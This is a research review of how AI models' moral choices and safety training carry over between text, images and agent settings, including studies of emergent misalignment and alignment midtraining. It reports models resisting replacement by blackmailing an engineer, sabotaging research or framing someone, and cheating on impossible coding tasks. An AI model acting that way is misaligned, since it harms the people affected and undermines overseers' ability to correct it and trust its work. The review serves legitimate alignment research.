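In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 84,000 computer-generated dilemmas. In one, the model is driving a car with faulty brakes towards six people. Turning would kill three other people instead, and the model has to say whether it will turn. The researchers gave six vision-language models each dilemma in three forms.

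In the text condition, the model read a short description. In the image condition, it received a single picture in the style of a simple video game, which showed the people as small figures and included the description as printed text. In the caption condition, the model first described the picture in detail and copied out the printed text, then chose from what it had written, without the picture.

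The caption condition separates two possible causes of a change in behaviour. A caption mentions scenery and other details that the short text leaves out, so a difference between text and caption shows the effect of added detail. A caption gives a model roughly the same information as the picture, so Yang and colleagues attribute any difference between caption and picture to seeing.

This separation is imperfect, because the caption prompt required the model to describe the consequences of each choice and the moral conflict. The model thus analysed the dilemma in writing before it chose. In the image condition it had to choose at once, and the lack of written analysis could explain a difference between the two conditions.

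### How the choices changed

The first experiment varied only the number of lives at stake, from one person saved for every ten killed to ten saved for every one killed. The models always gave their most likely answer, so a probability of 0.1 means a model chose to act in a tenth of the dilemmas.

In text, most models' choices depended on how many people acting would save and kill. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 acted with a probability of 0.1 when acting would kill ten times as many people as it saved, and 0.6 when it would save ten times as many as it killed. Captions produced similar results. With images, Llama's probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were.

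LLaVA, a 34-billion-parameter research model with little safety training, went from about 0.1 in text to nearly 1 with images. The images changed its usual answer from no to yes, but it barely responded to the numbers in any condition. The result may be less alarming than it looks, because "yes" means acting in the examples Yang and colleagues print of the dilemmas about numbers, and a habit of answering yes to questions about pictures could produce the same result. Rewording the questions so that "yes" meant doing nothing would test this.

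Two models did better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more consistent across the conditions than the 8-billion-parameter version, which suggests that larger models are less affected, though this is only one pair of models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the numbers about as well with images as with text.

A second experiment kept the numbers equal and varied other features of the dilemmas. Yang and colleagues measured each feature's effect as a change in the log odds of acting,

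ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability of acting. A negative effect means that the feature made the model less likely to act. One feature was whether the model had to harm someone as a means of saving others, as opposed to causing harm as a side effect. For Llama, the effect of this feature was −0.42 in text, −0.24 with captions and +0.06 with images. In text, it cut the odds of acting by about a third, and with images it made almost no difference. More than a third of the change had already appeared with captions, so added detail was part of the cause.

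The dilemmas also varied in whether the model itself would benefit from acting. For LLaVA, the effect of this benefit on the log odds of acting went from −0.17 in text to +0.46 with images, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a shift towards self-interest. Log odds can make small changes look large when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If LLaVA acted in 95 per cent of dilemmas without the benefit, an effect of +0.46 would raise this only to about 97 per cent.

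Most preferences between groups also shrank towards zero with images. In text, the models had strongly favoured saving people over animals and the young over the old. A separate analysis of trolley dilemmas attributed 95 per cent of the influences on the smaller Qwen model's choices to the characters' race, gender and profession when the model saw images, up from 58 per cent with captions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the weaker preferences, because the percentages are shares of a total. The characters' share could have grown simply because the number of lives had less influence, with its share falling from about 22 per cent to under 5.

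### The explanation by fast and slow thinking

Yang and colleagues explain their results with a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They propose that images activate something like intuition in the models, which overrides the more careful reasoning that text produces. The loss of sensitivity to numbers fits this proposal, since comparing death counts is a typical task for deliberate thinking.

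However, the models had little opportunity for slow thinking in text either, because the prompt limited them to answering yes or no in all three conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason internally before it answers, which may be why it kept weighing the numbers. *TokenSwap* (2026), a study of questions in which pictures replace some of the words, also found a smaller gap between text and images in reasoning models. Deliberation may therefore help with images, but these results don't show that text makes a model deliberate.

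The results for harm as a means contradict the theory more directly. In the research on people that Yang and colleagues cite, intuition makes people refuse to harm one person to save others, and deliberation makes them more willing. If images made the models more intuitive, they should have refused more often. Instead, Llama's tendency to refuse disappeared, and the effect of harm as a means on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini went from −0.02 with captions to +0.15 with images.

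Yang and colleagues also suggest that developers have done most of their safety training on text, so its effects may not extend to pictures. As evidence, they cite fewer refusals from Gemini when it was given images. But Gemini rarely refused in any condition, and in the larger set of dilemmas it refused 1.06 per cent of the time in text and 0.51 per cent with images. Gaps in safety training could still explain some of the other changes, but models also do worse with images on problems unrelated to safety.

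### Simpler explanations

One simpler explanation is that the models could not read the pictures, so Yang and colleagues asked each model to copy out the printed text. In the dilemmas about numbers, the copies were between 95 and 99.9 per cent similar to the original. Similarity was lower in the trolley dilemmas with varied characters, with GPT-4o mini at 67 per cent and Llama at 84 per cent, partly because a refusal to copy counted as a failure. In the caption condition, most models weighed the numbers when they worked from their own copies, so they must have copied the numbers well enough.

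But a model may still fail to use text that it can copy from a picture, as Lau and colleagues found with mathematical problems. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave models school arithmetic problems as text and as pictures of the same text. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, one of the models in the moral experiment, solved 93.6 per cent from text and 30.7 per cent from pictures. When it first copied the text and then worked only from its copy, it solved 94.8 per cent. These results follow the same pattern as those for the dilemmas, although arithmetic involves no moral intuition.

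According to Sun and colleagues, the main cause is that most models wrote far shorter answers when given pictures and skipped the steps of the calculation. This cannot fully explain the moral results, because the models had to answer yes or no in every condition. Their other findings apply more directly. Changing only the font moved scores by up to 38 percentage points, and handwriting gave the lowest scores, although two models tested on handwritten text copied nearly all of it correctly. An unfamiliar appearance can therefore disrupt how a model uses text it can read.

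*VISTA-Bench* (2026) likewise found that large, standard type could nearly remove the gap between typed text and pictures of text. The moral dilemmas were harder to read because the text shared the picture with a busy scene, and small drawings of the characters interrupted the sentences. But clearer type may not remove every inconsistency. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. None was consistent, even when the researchers allowed for reading errors.

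Moving a dilemma from the text condition to the image condition changed two things, because the words became part of a picture and a scene appeared around them. Two further conditions would separate these changes. The first would show the printed words on a plain background. If a model still ignored the numbers, the cause would be the way it processes printed text. The second would give the model typed words together with the scene. If it ignored the numbers then, the scene would be distracting it. Merely adding an image probably isn't enough to cause this, since *TokenSwap* found that blank white images changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

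The arithmetic gap was also easy to close. Sun and colleagues trained two models on solutions the models had written from text, paired with pictures of the same problems. The models were then at least as accurate with pictures as with text. If similar training on arithmetic alone also made a model's moral choices more consistent, that would be strong evidence that the gap in the dilemmas was not specific to morality.

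### Choosing between pictures of values

*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) included a better check of whether models understood the pictures. Its 224 questions, such as whether having children is a duty towards society, came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's attitudes. Each question had a pair of nearly identical pictures showing opposite answers. Six models had to choose the answer typical of a given country, either from the words or from the pictures.

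The models averaged 72.8 per cent with words and 62.6 per cent with pictures, where guessing would score 50. In a separate test, they matched both pictures to the right written answers 86.5 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues counted only the questions on which a model had matched the pictures correctly, the models still scored higher with words (72.6 per cent) than with pictures (64.9 per cent). The gap on these questions was 11.1 points for Mistral's model and 1.9 for GPT-5.4 mini.

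Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble applying what they know about a country to pictures they have correctly identified. But the matching test was easier than the main task in one respect, because it showed the models the written answers. In the main task, a model had to work out what the difference between the two pictures meant. It might be able to match the right picture to the word "agree" but not think of agreement when it sees the picture without the word.

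The questions also tested a model's knowledge of other people's values. A model can have learned that most people in a country favour large families without favouring them in its own choices. The study therefore shows that knowledge about values carries over only partly from words to pictures, but it does not show whether a model's own values carry over.

### Judgments that make too little use of the image

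*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that models rely too little on images, the opposite of what we would expect if images overwhelmed careful judgment. The study paired each of 8,444 images with one or more written actions, and people rated how morally acceptable each action was in that setting. For example, accepting an open bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky, but people found it less worrying when the picture showed an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place.

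Six models rated the same actions. For pairs of actions in the same setting that people rated clearly differently, the models' ratings matched people's order 53 to 62 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and a held-out person's ratings scored 72 per cent against the other people's. The models' scores partly reflect a coarse scale, because they had to give whole numbers from 1 to 5 and a tie counted as half right.

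The models' explanations often mentioned the picture without relying on it. Where people had needed the picture to make their judgment, an automated judge classified 54 to 79 per cent of the explanations as based on the written action alone or on no clear evidence. The judge agreed with human reviewers only 71.5 per cent of the time, so Park and colleagues also replaced pictures with a grey patch. This often left a model's rating unchanged, even when its explanation seemed to depend on the picture.

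This study did not give models the same dilemma in text and as an image, so it cannot show whether their choices would have changed. But it makes it less likely that images generally override text. Models may rely mainly on typed text. In Park and colleagues' test, the typed text described the action, and the models neglected the picture. In the image condition of the dilemmas, the only typed text was an instruction to answer yes or no, and all the morally relevant facts were in the picture.

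### A choice inside a story

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a short written dilemma with a scene from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. The model plays an android deciding whether to shoot another android, which is the only way to get information needed to protect people. In the game version, the model received screenshots and dialogue and kept a memory of the story so far.

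Nine of the 12 models shot the android significantly less often in the game than in the written version. GPT-4.1 mini shot it every time in the written version and never in the game. The other three models shot it in fewer than 4 per cent of cases in the written version, so their rates had little room to fall.

To find the cause, the researchers added dialogue and images to the written dilemma separately and then together. The table shows how often each model shot the android, in per cent.

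| Model | Text only | With images | With dialogue | With both | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.3 | 40.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1 | 13.6 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6 | 41.1 | 13.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 38.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 19.9 | 53.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

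Dialogue alone made every model less likely to shoot, and for Gemma and both Mistral models it had a larger effect than images. A change in the written story can therefore alter a choice as much as a change of modality. Dialogue and images together made Mistral Small 3.1 more likely to shoot and the other models less likely. Rewriting the prompts in the third person significantly changed the results in 13 of 35 comparisons, and the direction differed by model.

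Some models may also have known the game, which came out in 2018, and made the choices they had read that players make. Replacing the characters' names in the written dilemma had no consistent effect, but models could still have recognized the scene from the screenshots.

The effect of images on moral choices seems to depend on the content of the picture, the story around it and the model. In the first study, images made some models more willing to harm one person for the sake of others, but in the game they usually made models less willing to harm an android for the sake of people. These results are evidence against the idea that pictures make models careless about harm.

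### Recognizing harm in a modality left out of training

Recognition of harmful content carries over between modalities much more reliably. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to classify text, images, video and sound as safe or harmful and to explain its decisions. In one experiment, they left one of the four modalities out of this training and tested the classifier on that modality. The table gives the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

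| Modality tested | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Sound | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered scores by at most 3.4 points. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of the original model averaged only 56.3 on the study's main image tests. The classifier therefore probably learned much of how to recognize harmful images from training on the other modalities.

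Zhu and colleagues conclude that the classifier learned what harmful content has in common across modalities. This is plausible, but the test required less generalization than it seems to. The original model could already process all four modalities, so the training only had to teach it which things to call harmful. One of the two audio tests consisted of written prompts read aloud by a computer, so the classifier may have needed to do little more than recognize the same words. Every training example also came with a written explanation of the decision, so the training always included some text.

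### What recognition and choice suggest about values

A concept of harm seems to carry over to a new modality with little loss, at least in a model that already connects the modalities. Choices that depend on harm are less stable, perhaps partly because they require more than detecting it. To classify a picture of a burning house as dangerous, a model only has to detect the danger. In most of the dilemmas about numbers, people die whichever option the model chooses, so it also has to work out who each option harms, compare the two outcomes and give the comparison some weight in its answer.

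The two results don't establish that concepts generalize while values don't, because they come from different models and only the classifier was trained extensively on the task in the test. Some training that changes a model's choices also has effects across modalities, as the next section describes. With images, Llama's choices favoured neither more deaths nor fewer, so they don't show a different goal. Its preference for saving more lives failed to affect its answers, possibly because the model lost track of the numbers.

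Yang and colleagues found that the internal activity of two Qwen models clustered roughly by the moral concern their answers favoured. They interpret this as a sign of moral understanding, but activity that predicts a choice need not cause it. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three models the same ordinary multiple-choice questions with sound or with images. They found some directions in the models' activity that encoded the answer, and others that predicted whether a model's answer would differ between sound and images.

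Shifting the activity along the answer directions often changed the answer, but shifting it along the directions that predicted disagreement, or along random ones, had almost no effect. When Cho and Park shifted the activity along the answer directions for only one modality, the model began to give conflicting answers, while the same shift in both modalities mostly preserved agreement. A similar experiment on moral dilemmas could show whether a value found in a model's activity on text also controls its choices about pictures.

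A simpler test would use one model and one set of pictures. Before asking for a choice, the experimenter would ask in separate sessions how many people each option would kill and whether the plan uses anyone's death as a means. If the model answered these questions wrongly, its unusual choices would probably come from poor perception. If it answered correctly but still ignored the numbers when choosing, it would have the relevant concepts without consistently acting on them. A model that answered correctly and reliably chose the option with more deaths would be stronger evidence of a different goal. None of these studies found such a model.

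## Training values in one setting and testing them in another

The moral dilemmas tested values that models already had, and outsiders do not know exactly what training produced those values. Researchers have more control when they change a model's values with examples they have chosen, then test the model in a setting those examples did not cover. In some experiments, a little training in one setting changed behaviour in many other settings, but in other experiments the effect faded once the model began a different kind of task.

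### From racist answers about faces to unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it with other kinds of bad examples and with reinforcement learning.

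*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) tested whether it also crosses modalities. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples, each combining a photograph of a face, a prejudiced question about the person and a racist answer. They then gave the model 150 written prompts about general knowledge and reasoning, and 250 questions about everyday photographs. Another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100, and Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question.

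They also varied how much the training could change the model. They left each grid of parameters *W* as it was and trained an addition to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The grid *B* has only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, training adjusts 16,000 numbers when *r* is 8 and 256,000 when *r* is 128.

| Size of the addition (*r*) | Written prompts | Questions about photographs |
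|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.19 | 39.12 |
| 128 | 41.19 | 70.71 |

The original model scored 1.37 on the photographs. With the larger addition, harmful behaviour learned from pictures of faces carried over to prompts without pictures. Almost none carried over with the smaller addition, although the answers about photographs were already much worse.

Gulati and Raval conclude that safety tests using only text can miss much of the damage. The model with the small addition supports this, because a developer who tested it only on text would have noticed nothing. But the experiment does not show that images bring out bad values more strongly than text, since the two tests used different questions. The judge also had instructions to count misdescribing a picture as misalignment, and it gave one fine-tuned model a score of 95 for describing a skydiving scene that was not in the photograph. Some of the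 higher score on images may therefore reflect damage to the model's accuracy.

The researchers also report a score of 39.12 for a training set in which only 10 per cent of the examples were harmful. That score and its margin of error are identical to those for the smaller addition, so one of the two results may be a mistake.

Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples with images lowered the score on photographs from 70.71 to 40.79. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with language models, a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

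### How the effect changes with distance

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to a change in the model's character. They compared a model's active features before and after fine-tuning and found several that they associate with a "misaligned persona". One feature, for toxic speech, controlled the harmful behaviour most strongly. If fine-tuning strengthens such a general character, bad behaviour could appear on any subject and in any modality.

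Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is more local. They took the original model's internal activity *x* for each test prompt, and the average activity *c* for the prompts in the harmful training set, and calculated the distance between them:

*d* = 1 − (*x* · *c*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The researchers used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the bad examples and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73, so models tended to behave worse on closer prompts. The researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each network's best layer, both of which tend to strengthen a correlation. However, the same method gave a correlation of only −0.07 for models without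 the harmful training.

Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into short computer functions, roughly halved the misalignment on average, even though the content stayed the same. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar between models trained on bad medical advice and those trained on bad financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but unrelated between models trained on bad medical advice and those trained on insecure code (−0.04).

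A model might still have acquired a bad character that appears mainly in situations resembling its fine-tuning data. Li, Dai and colleagues object that when models were prompted to play an evil character, their behavior did not depend on how closely the situation resembled that data. This is evidence against a complete change of character, but a prompt may apply a character more evenly across situations than fine-tuning does.

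### Giving ethical advice and acting on it

Most tests of whether good behaviour carries over to a new setting have compared conversation with agent work, in which a model uses tools and takes several actions by itself. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that some models followed the rules in text but broke them when given tools with the same prompts and policies.

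A common test of this kind measures agentic misalignment. A model working for a fictional company reads in its emails that the company will replace it, and could prevent this by harming someone. In this test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

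Researchers tried to correct harmful behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 with several sets of examples. The table shows how often the model took the harmful option afterwards, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens (millions) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with harmless choices | 30 | 15% |
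| Near-copies in which the model also reasons about ethics | about 30 | 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The advice was much less like the test, because the user had the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

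Training on near-copies of the test improved behavior more narrowly. Anthropic used such examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A good score on a test that resembles the training is therefore weak evidence that a model has acquired the intended value.

Kutasov and colleagues infer that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating it. This is plausible, but the advice was also prepared more carefully than the near-copies. Claude rewrote every answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it intends Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent, so discussing ethical dilemmas was not enough on its own. Rewriting the near-copies in the same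 way would help show how much of the advantage came from the type of example and how much from the quality of the answers.

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target situations like the test. The researchers suggest that a model falls back on what it learned about AI characters from ordinary text when its safety training does not cover a situation. In support, they found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a scenario where the AI had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour was evidently tied to the name.

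Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on answers to single requests for advice improved results on all four tests of behaviour in unfamiliar situations, two of which involved tools. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests. In early attempts, the model trained on documents could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

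### One set of preferences and two possible values

Good behaviour in training often fits several values, so the examples alone cannot determine which one a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which value a model learns by training it on documents before the examples. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training and its fine-tuning, and a model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave.

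The researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

The copy that had read about affordability then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both effects were weaker without the cheese conversations. The documents therefore influenced which broader value the model learned from the conversations, and the conversations strengthened that value. Using documents to influence generalization in this way could help prevent goal misgeneralization.

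Li, Wichers and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They trained models on documents about a spec, then on short conversations that demonstrated it. Harmful choices fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. When models were trained on conversations with written reasoning but without the documents, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent. With enough of these conversations, however, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them.

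The test differed from the training more in format than in content. The training conversations were short and did not involve work as an agent, but the spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends do not justify harmful means. These ideas apply directly to a model that discovers it will be replaced. The result shows that principles learned from text can affect actions, but not that they would help with an unrelated temptation.

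The researchers also compared specs that shared the same five rules. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced harmful choices, and so did adding more detailed rules. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse breaking it. In Qwen2.5, such reasoning appeared in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with more detailed rules and 2 per cent with explanations.

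### Documents that had little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reached a less encouraging conclusion. The researchers took three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behaved badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

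On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies ranked as expected. Questions from a textbook on AI safety were slightly less like the documents, and the differences on them were smaller. In tests of conversation, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour mostly did about equally well, though the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on one benchmark. In tests as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

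OpenAI suggests that training a model on documents about misalignment of any kind may make the subject more prominent to it, which could help it learn good behaviour later. That would explain why both copies did at least as well in conversation as the one trained without them. This is a hypothesis, and the experiment tested only one collection of documents.

Training on documents can also change how a model describes a value without changing how that value affects its later learning. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling them during this later training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment.

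In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what makes the effect of documents so fragile. Their models chose ships for trading voyages, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens that included documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices in which the same ship met both goals. When the goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

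The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with choices that put profit first. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it could still recall the rules and endorsed them when asked. In the opposite experiment, a model trained on documents about profit chose profit 46 per cent of the time, down from 92. So documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a few clear examples can outweigh the documents.

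Rules that appeared only in the documents also had a limited effect. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's rules and tested the models on the other two. The documents raised GLM's compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules instead of demonstrating them.

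### Rewarding good behaviour in one subject

Training can also reward good behaviour directly. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary mixture of reinforcement learning tasks with conversations about health, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution about serious risks. They compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

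The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all the tests was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The researchers tested other explanations with a second model, trained on conversations covering 12 subjects. This model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including some that used tools. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the benefit came from what the training rewarded. The second model also refused more requests on the safety tests, 23.9 per cent compared with 13.2 per cent for the ordinary model. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when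 the researchers counted only questions both models answered.

This is stronger evidence of wide generalization than a single test of blackmail, because the tests came from many researchers and took many forms. Although the health experiment tested the model on a new subject, it often tested traits the model had already practised in training. For example, a model rewarded for admitting that it cannot verify a medical study has practised much the same honesty that a test of deception measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a small number of general traits.

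They also found that a model trained in this way resisted emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore have provided some of the protection.

### Trained characters in agents

Some developers use character training to give a model a consistent personality or set of principles. An experiment in May 2026 tested how well this training carries over from conversation to work as an agent. It used three small open models that Maiya and colleagues had trained to show sarcastic, poetic, loving or other characters. The experiment used a classifier to try to identify each model's character, first from its replies in conversation and then from emails it wrote while using tools to complete a task.

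The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 to 0.94 for conversation but 0.29 to 0.55 for the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character remained in the emails. In a follow-up, having the models draft emails without the agent's tools and instructions recovered most of the loss.

Part of the fall may come from the classifier, which had learned to recognize characters from conversations. A weaker style also doesn't necessarily mean a weaker value, since a sarcastic person may write a polite business email without becoming a different person.

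In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, example answers and rewards to train the text-only gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules, including avoiding harm, never cheating on a test and preferring certain American cheeses. The trained models almost always chose those cheeses. They also cheated less often on written tasks whose instructions revealed how to exploit the scoring.

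But on impossible programming tasks, they cheated about as often as the original model. They also did no better on the test of agentic misalignment, where two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning in programming environments that rewarded cheating, and the models learned to cheat. Mixing in conversations that rewarded the five rules, including the one against cheating, made no difference to cheating in code. But on the written tasks, the trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same reinforcement learning. The rule against cheating therefore still had some effect in a setting like the one where the models had learned it, even though they broke it in code.

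### Why the results conflict

The table compares the main attempts to teach good behaviour in one setting and measure it in another.

| Study | Model | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethical advice in conversation | Agent tempted to cause harm | Harmful choices fell from 22% to about 1% |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Documents, then conversations | Agent facing replacement | Harmful choices fell from 68% to 5% |
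| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Advice in conversation | Four tests, two with tools | All four improved |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | OpenAI model | Rewards in health conversations | Other subjects, including code | 17 of 19 tests improved |
| Baines and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Documents, then examples of five rules | Two rules without examples | Compliance rose from 19% to 53% |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | Documents, then mathematics and coding | Work as an agent | No consistent effect |
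| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Documents, examples and rewards | Agent facing replacement or impossible code | No improvement |

Distance from training cannot explain the pattern by itself, since advice in conversation and rewards in health conversations both affected very different tasks. The training that followed the documents probably matters more. Li, Wichers and colleagues followed them with demonstrations of the same principles, and the reinforcement learning that Kutasov and colleagues used to test persistence also rewarded harmlessness. But OpenAI followed its documents with tasks that rewarded only correct solutions. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, so it did not have to persist through a long period of training that didn't reward it.

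The type of later training may also matter. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, documents about the charter clearly affected a Gemma 4 model after imitation training but had very little effect after reinforcement learning, even though the choices in training were consistent with both motives.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. OpenAI's blackmail test was one of the few on which the copy trained on good behaviour did better than the copy trained on bad behaviour, as in Anthropic's results. If OpenAI had used only that test, the training would have looked successful.

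Khursheed and colleagues may have found so little benefit because they trained their documents into a finished model that had already learned to reason and use tools. Kutasov and colleagues started from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, and Google DeepMind also had more success with documents when it started from an earlier stage of training. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because the cheese experiment worked on a model with only 8 billion parameters.

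Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference, but they trained only one model on each version, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their reasons were unusual too. In one version, they told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depended on the world's trust. Li, Wichers and colleagues explained why each rule made sense, which gives a model more to apply in a new situation.

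The studies do not measure the distance between training and test settings in the same way. A health conversation and a programming task look very different, but both may require the model to be honest about what it has done. A story about an honest AI and a task for an agent may have less in common for the model, even if both concern honesty. Li, Dai and colleagues measure distance using the model's internal activity, and their method could put these experiments and tests with images on one scale.

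## Whether goals generalize as far as concepts do

Some researchers expect a model's values to carry over to new situations because its concepts do. Suppose developers train a model in written conversations not to help people hurt others, and later start giving it photographs. The argument that the model will remain harmless has four steps:

1. Concepts that the model learned from text, such as harm, also apply to photographs.
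2. The goal it acquired in training refers to the concept of harm, not to particular words or kinds of request.
3. A photograph of something harmful activates that concept when the model chooses what to do.
4. Training gave the model the goal of avoiding harm, not some other goal that recommended the same answers in every training conversation, such as pleasing the people who rated them.

The evidence is strongest that concepts transfer. GPT-J could caption photographs once a simple map connected it to an image encoder, and a classifier whose safety training left out images still recognized harmful ones almost as well. The evidence that goals refer to general concepts is mixed. Rewarding honesty in conversations about health made a model cheat less in code, but training a model on racist answers about photographs of faces hardly affected its replies to written prompts when the training could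 change the model only a little. The moral dilemmas bear on whether a picture activates a concept when a model makes a choice. Several models could copy the number of people at risk from a picture but ignored it when they chose.

Transfer of a skill cannot show that training picked out the intended goal. Let *G*₁ be the goal of avoiding harm, *G*₂ the goal of pleasing raters, and *E* the observation that the model recognizes danger in a new kind of picture. By Bayes' theorem,

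P(*G*₁ | *E*) / P(*G*₂ | *E*) = [P(*E* | *G*₁) / P(*E* | *G*₂)] × [P(*G*₁) / P(*G*₂)]

A model needs to recognize danger both to avoid harm and to please raters who dislike harm. Both goals make *E* about equally likely, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request that it knows the raters would approve. If refusal has a probability of 0.9 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second, the odds in favour of the first goal rise ninefold.

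### Two goals that fit the same training

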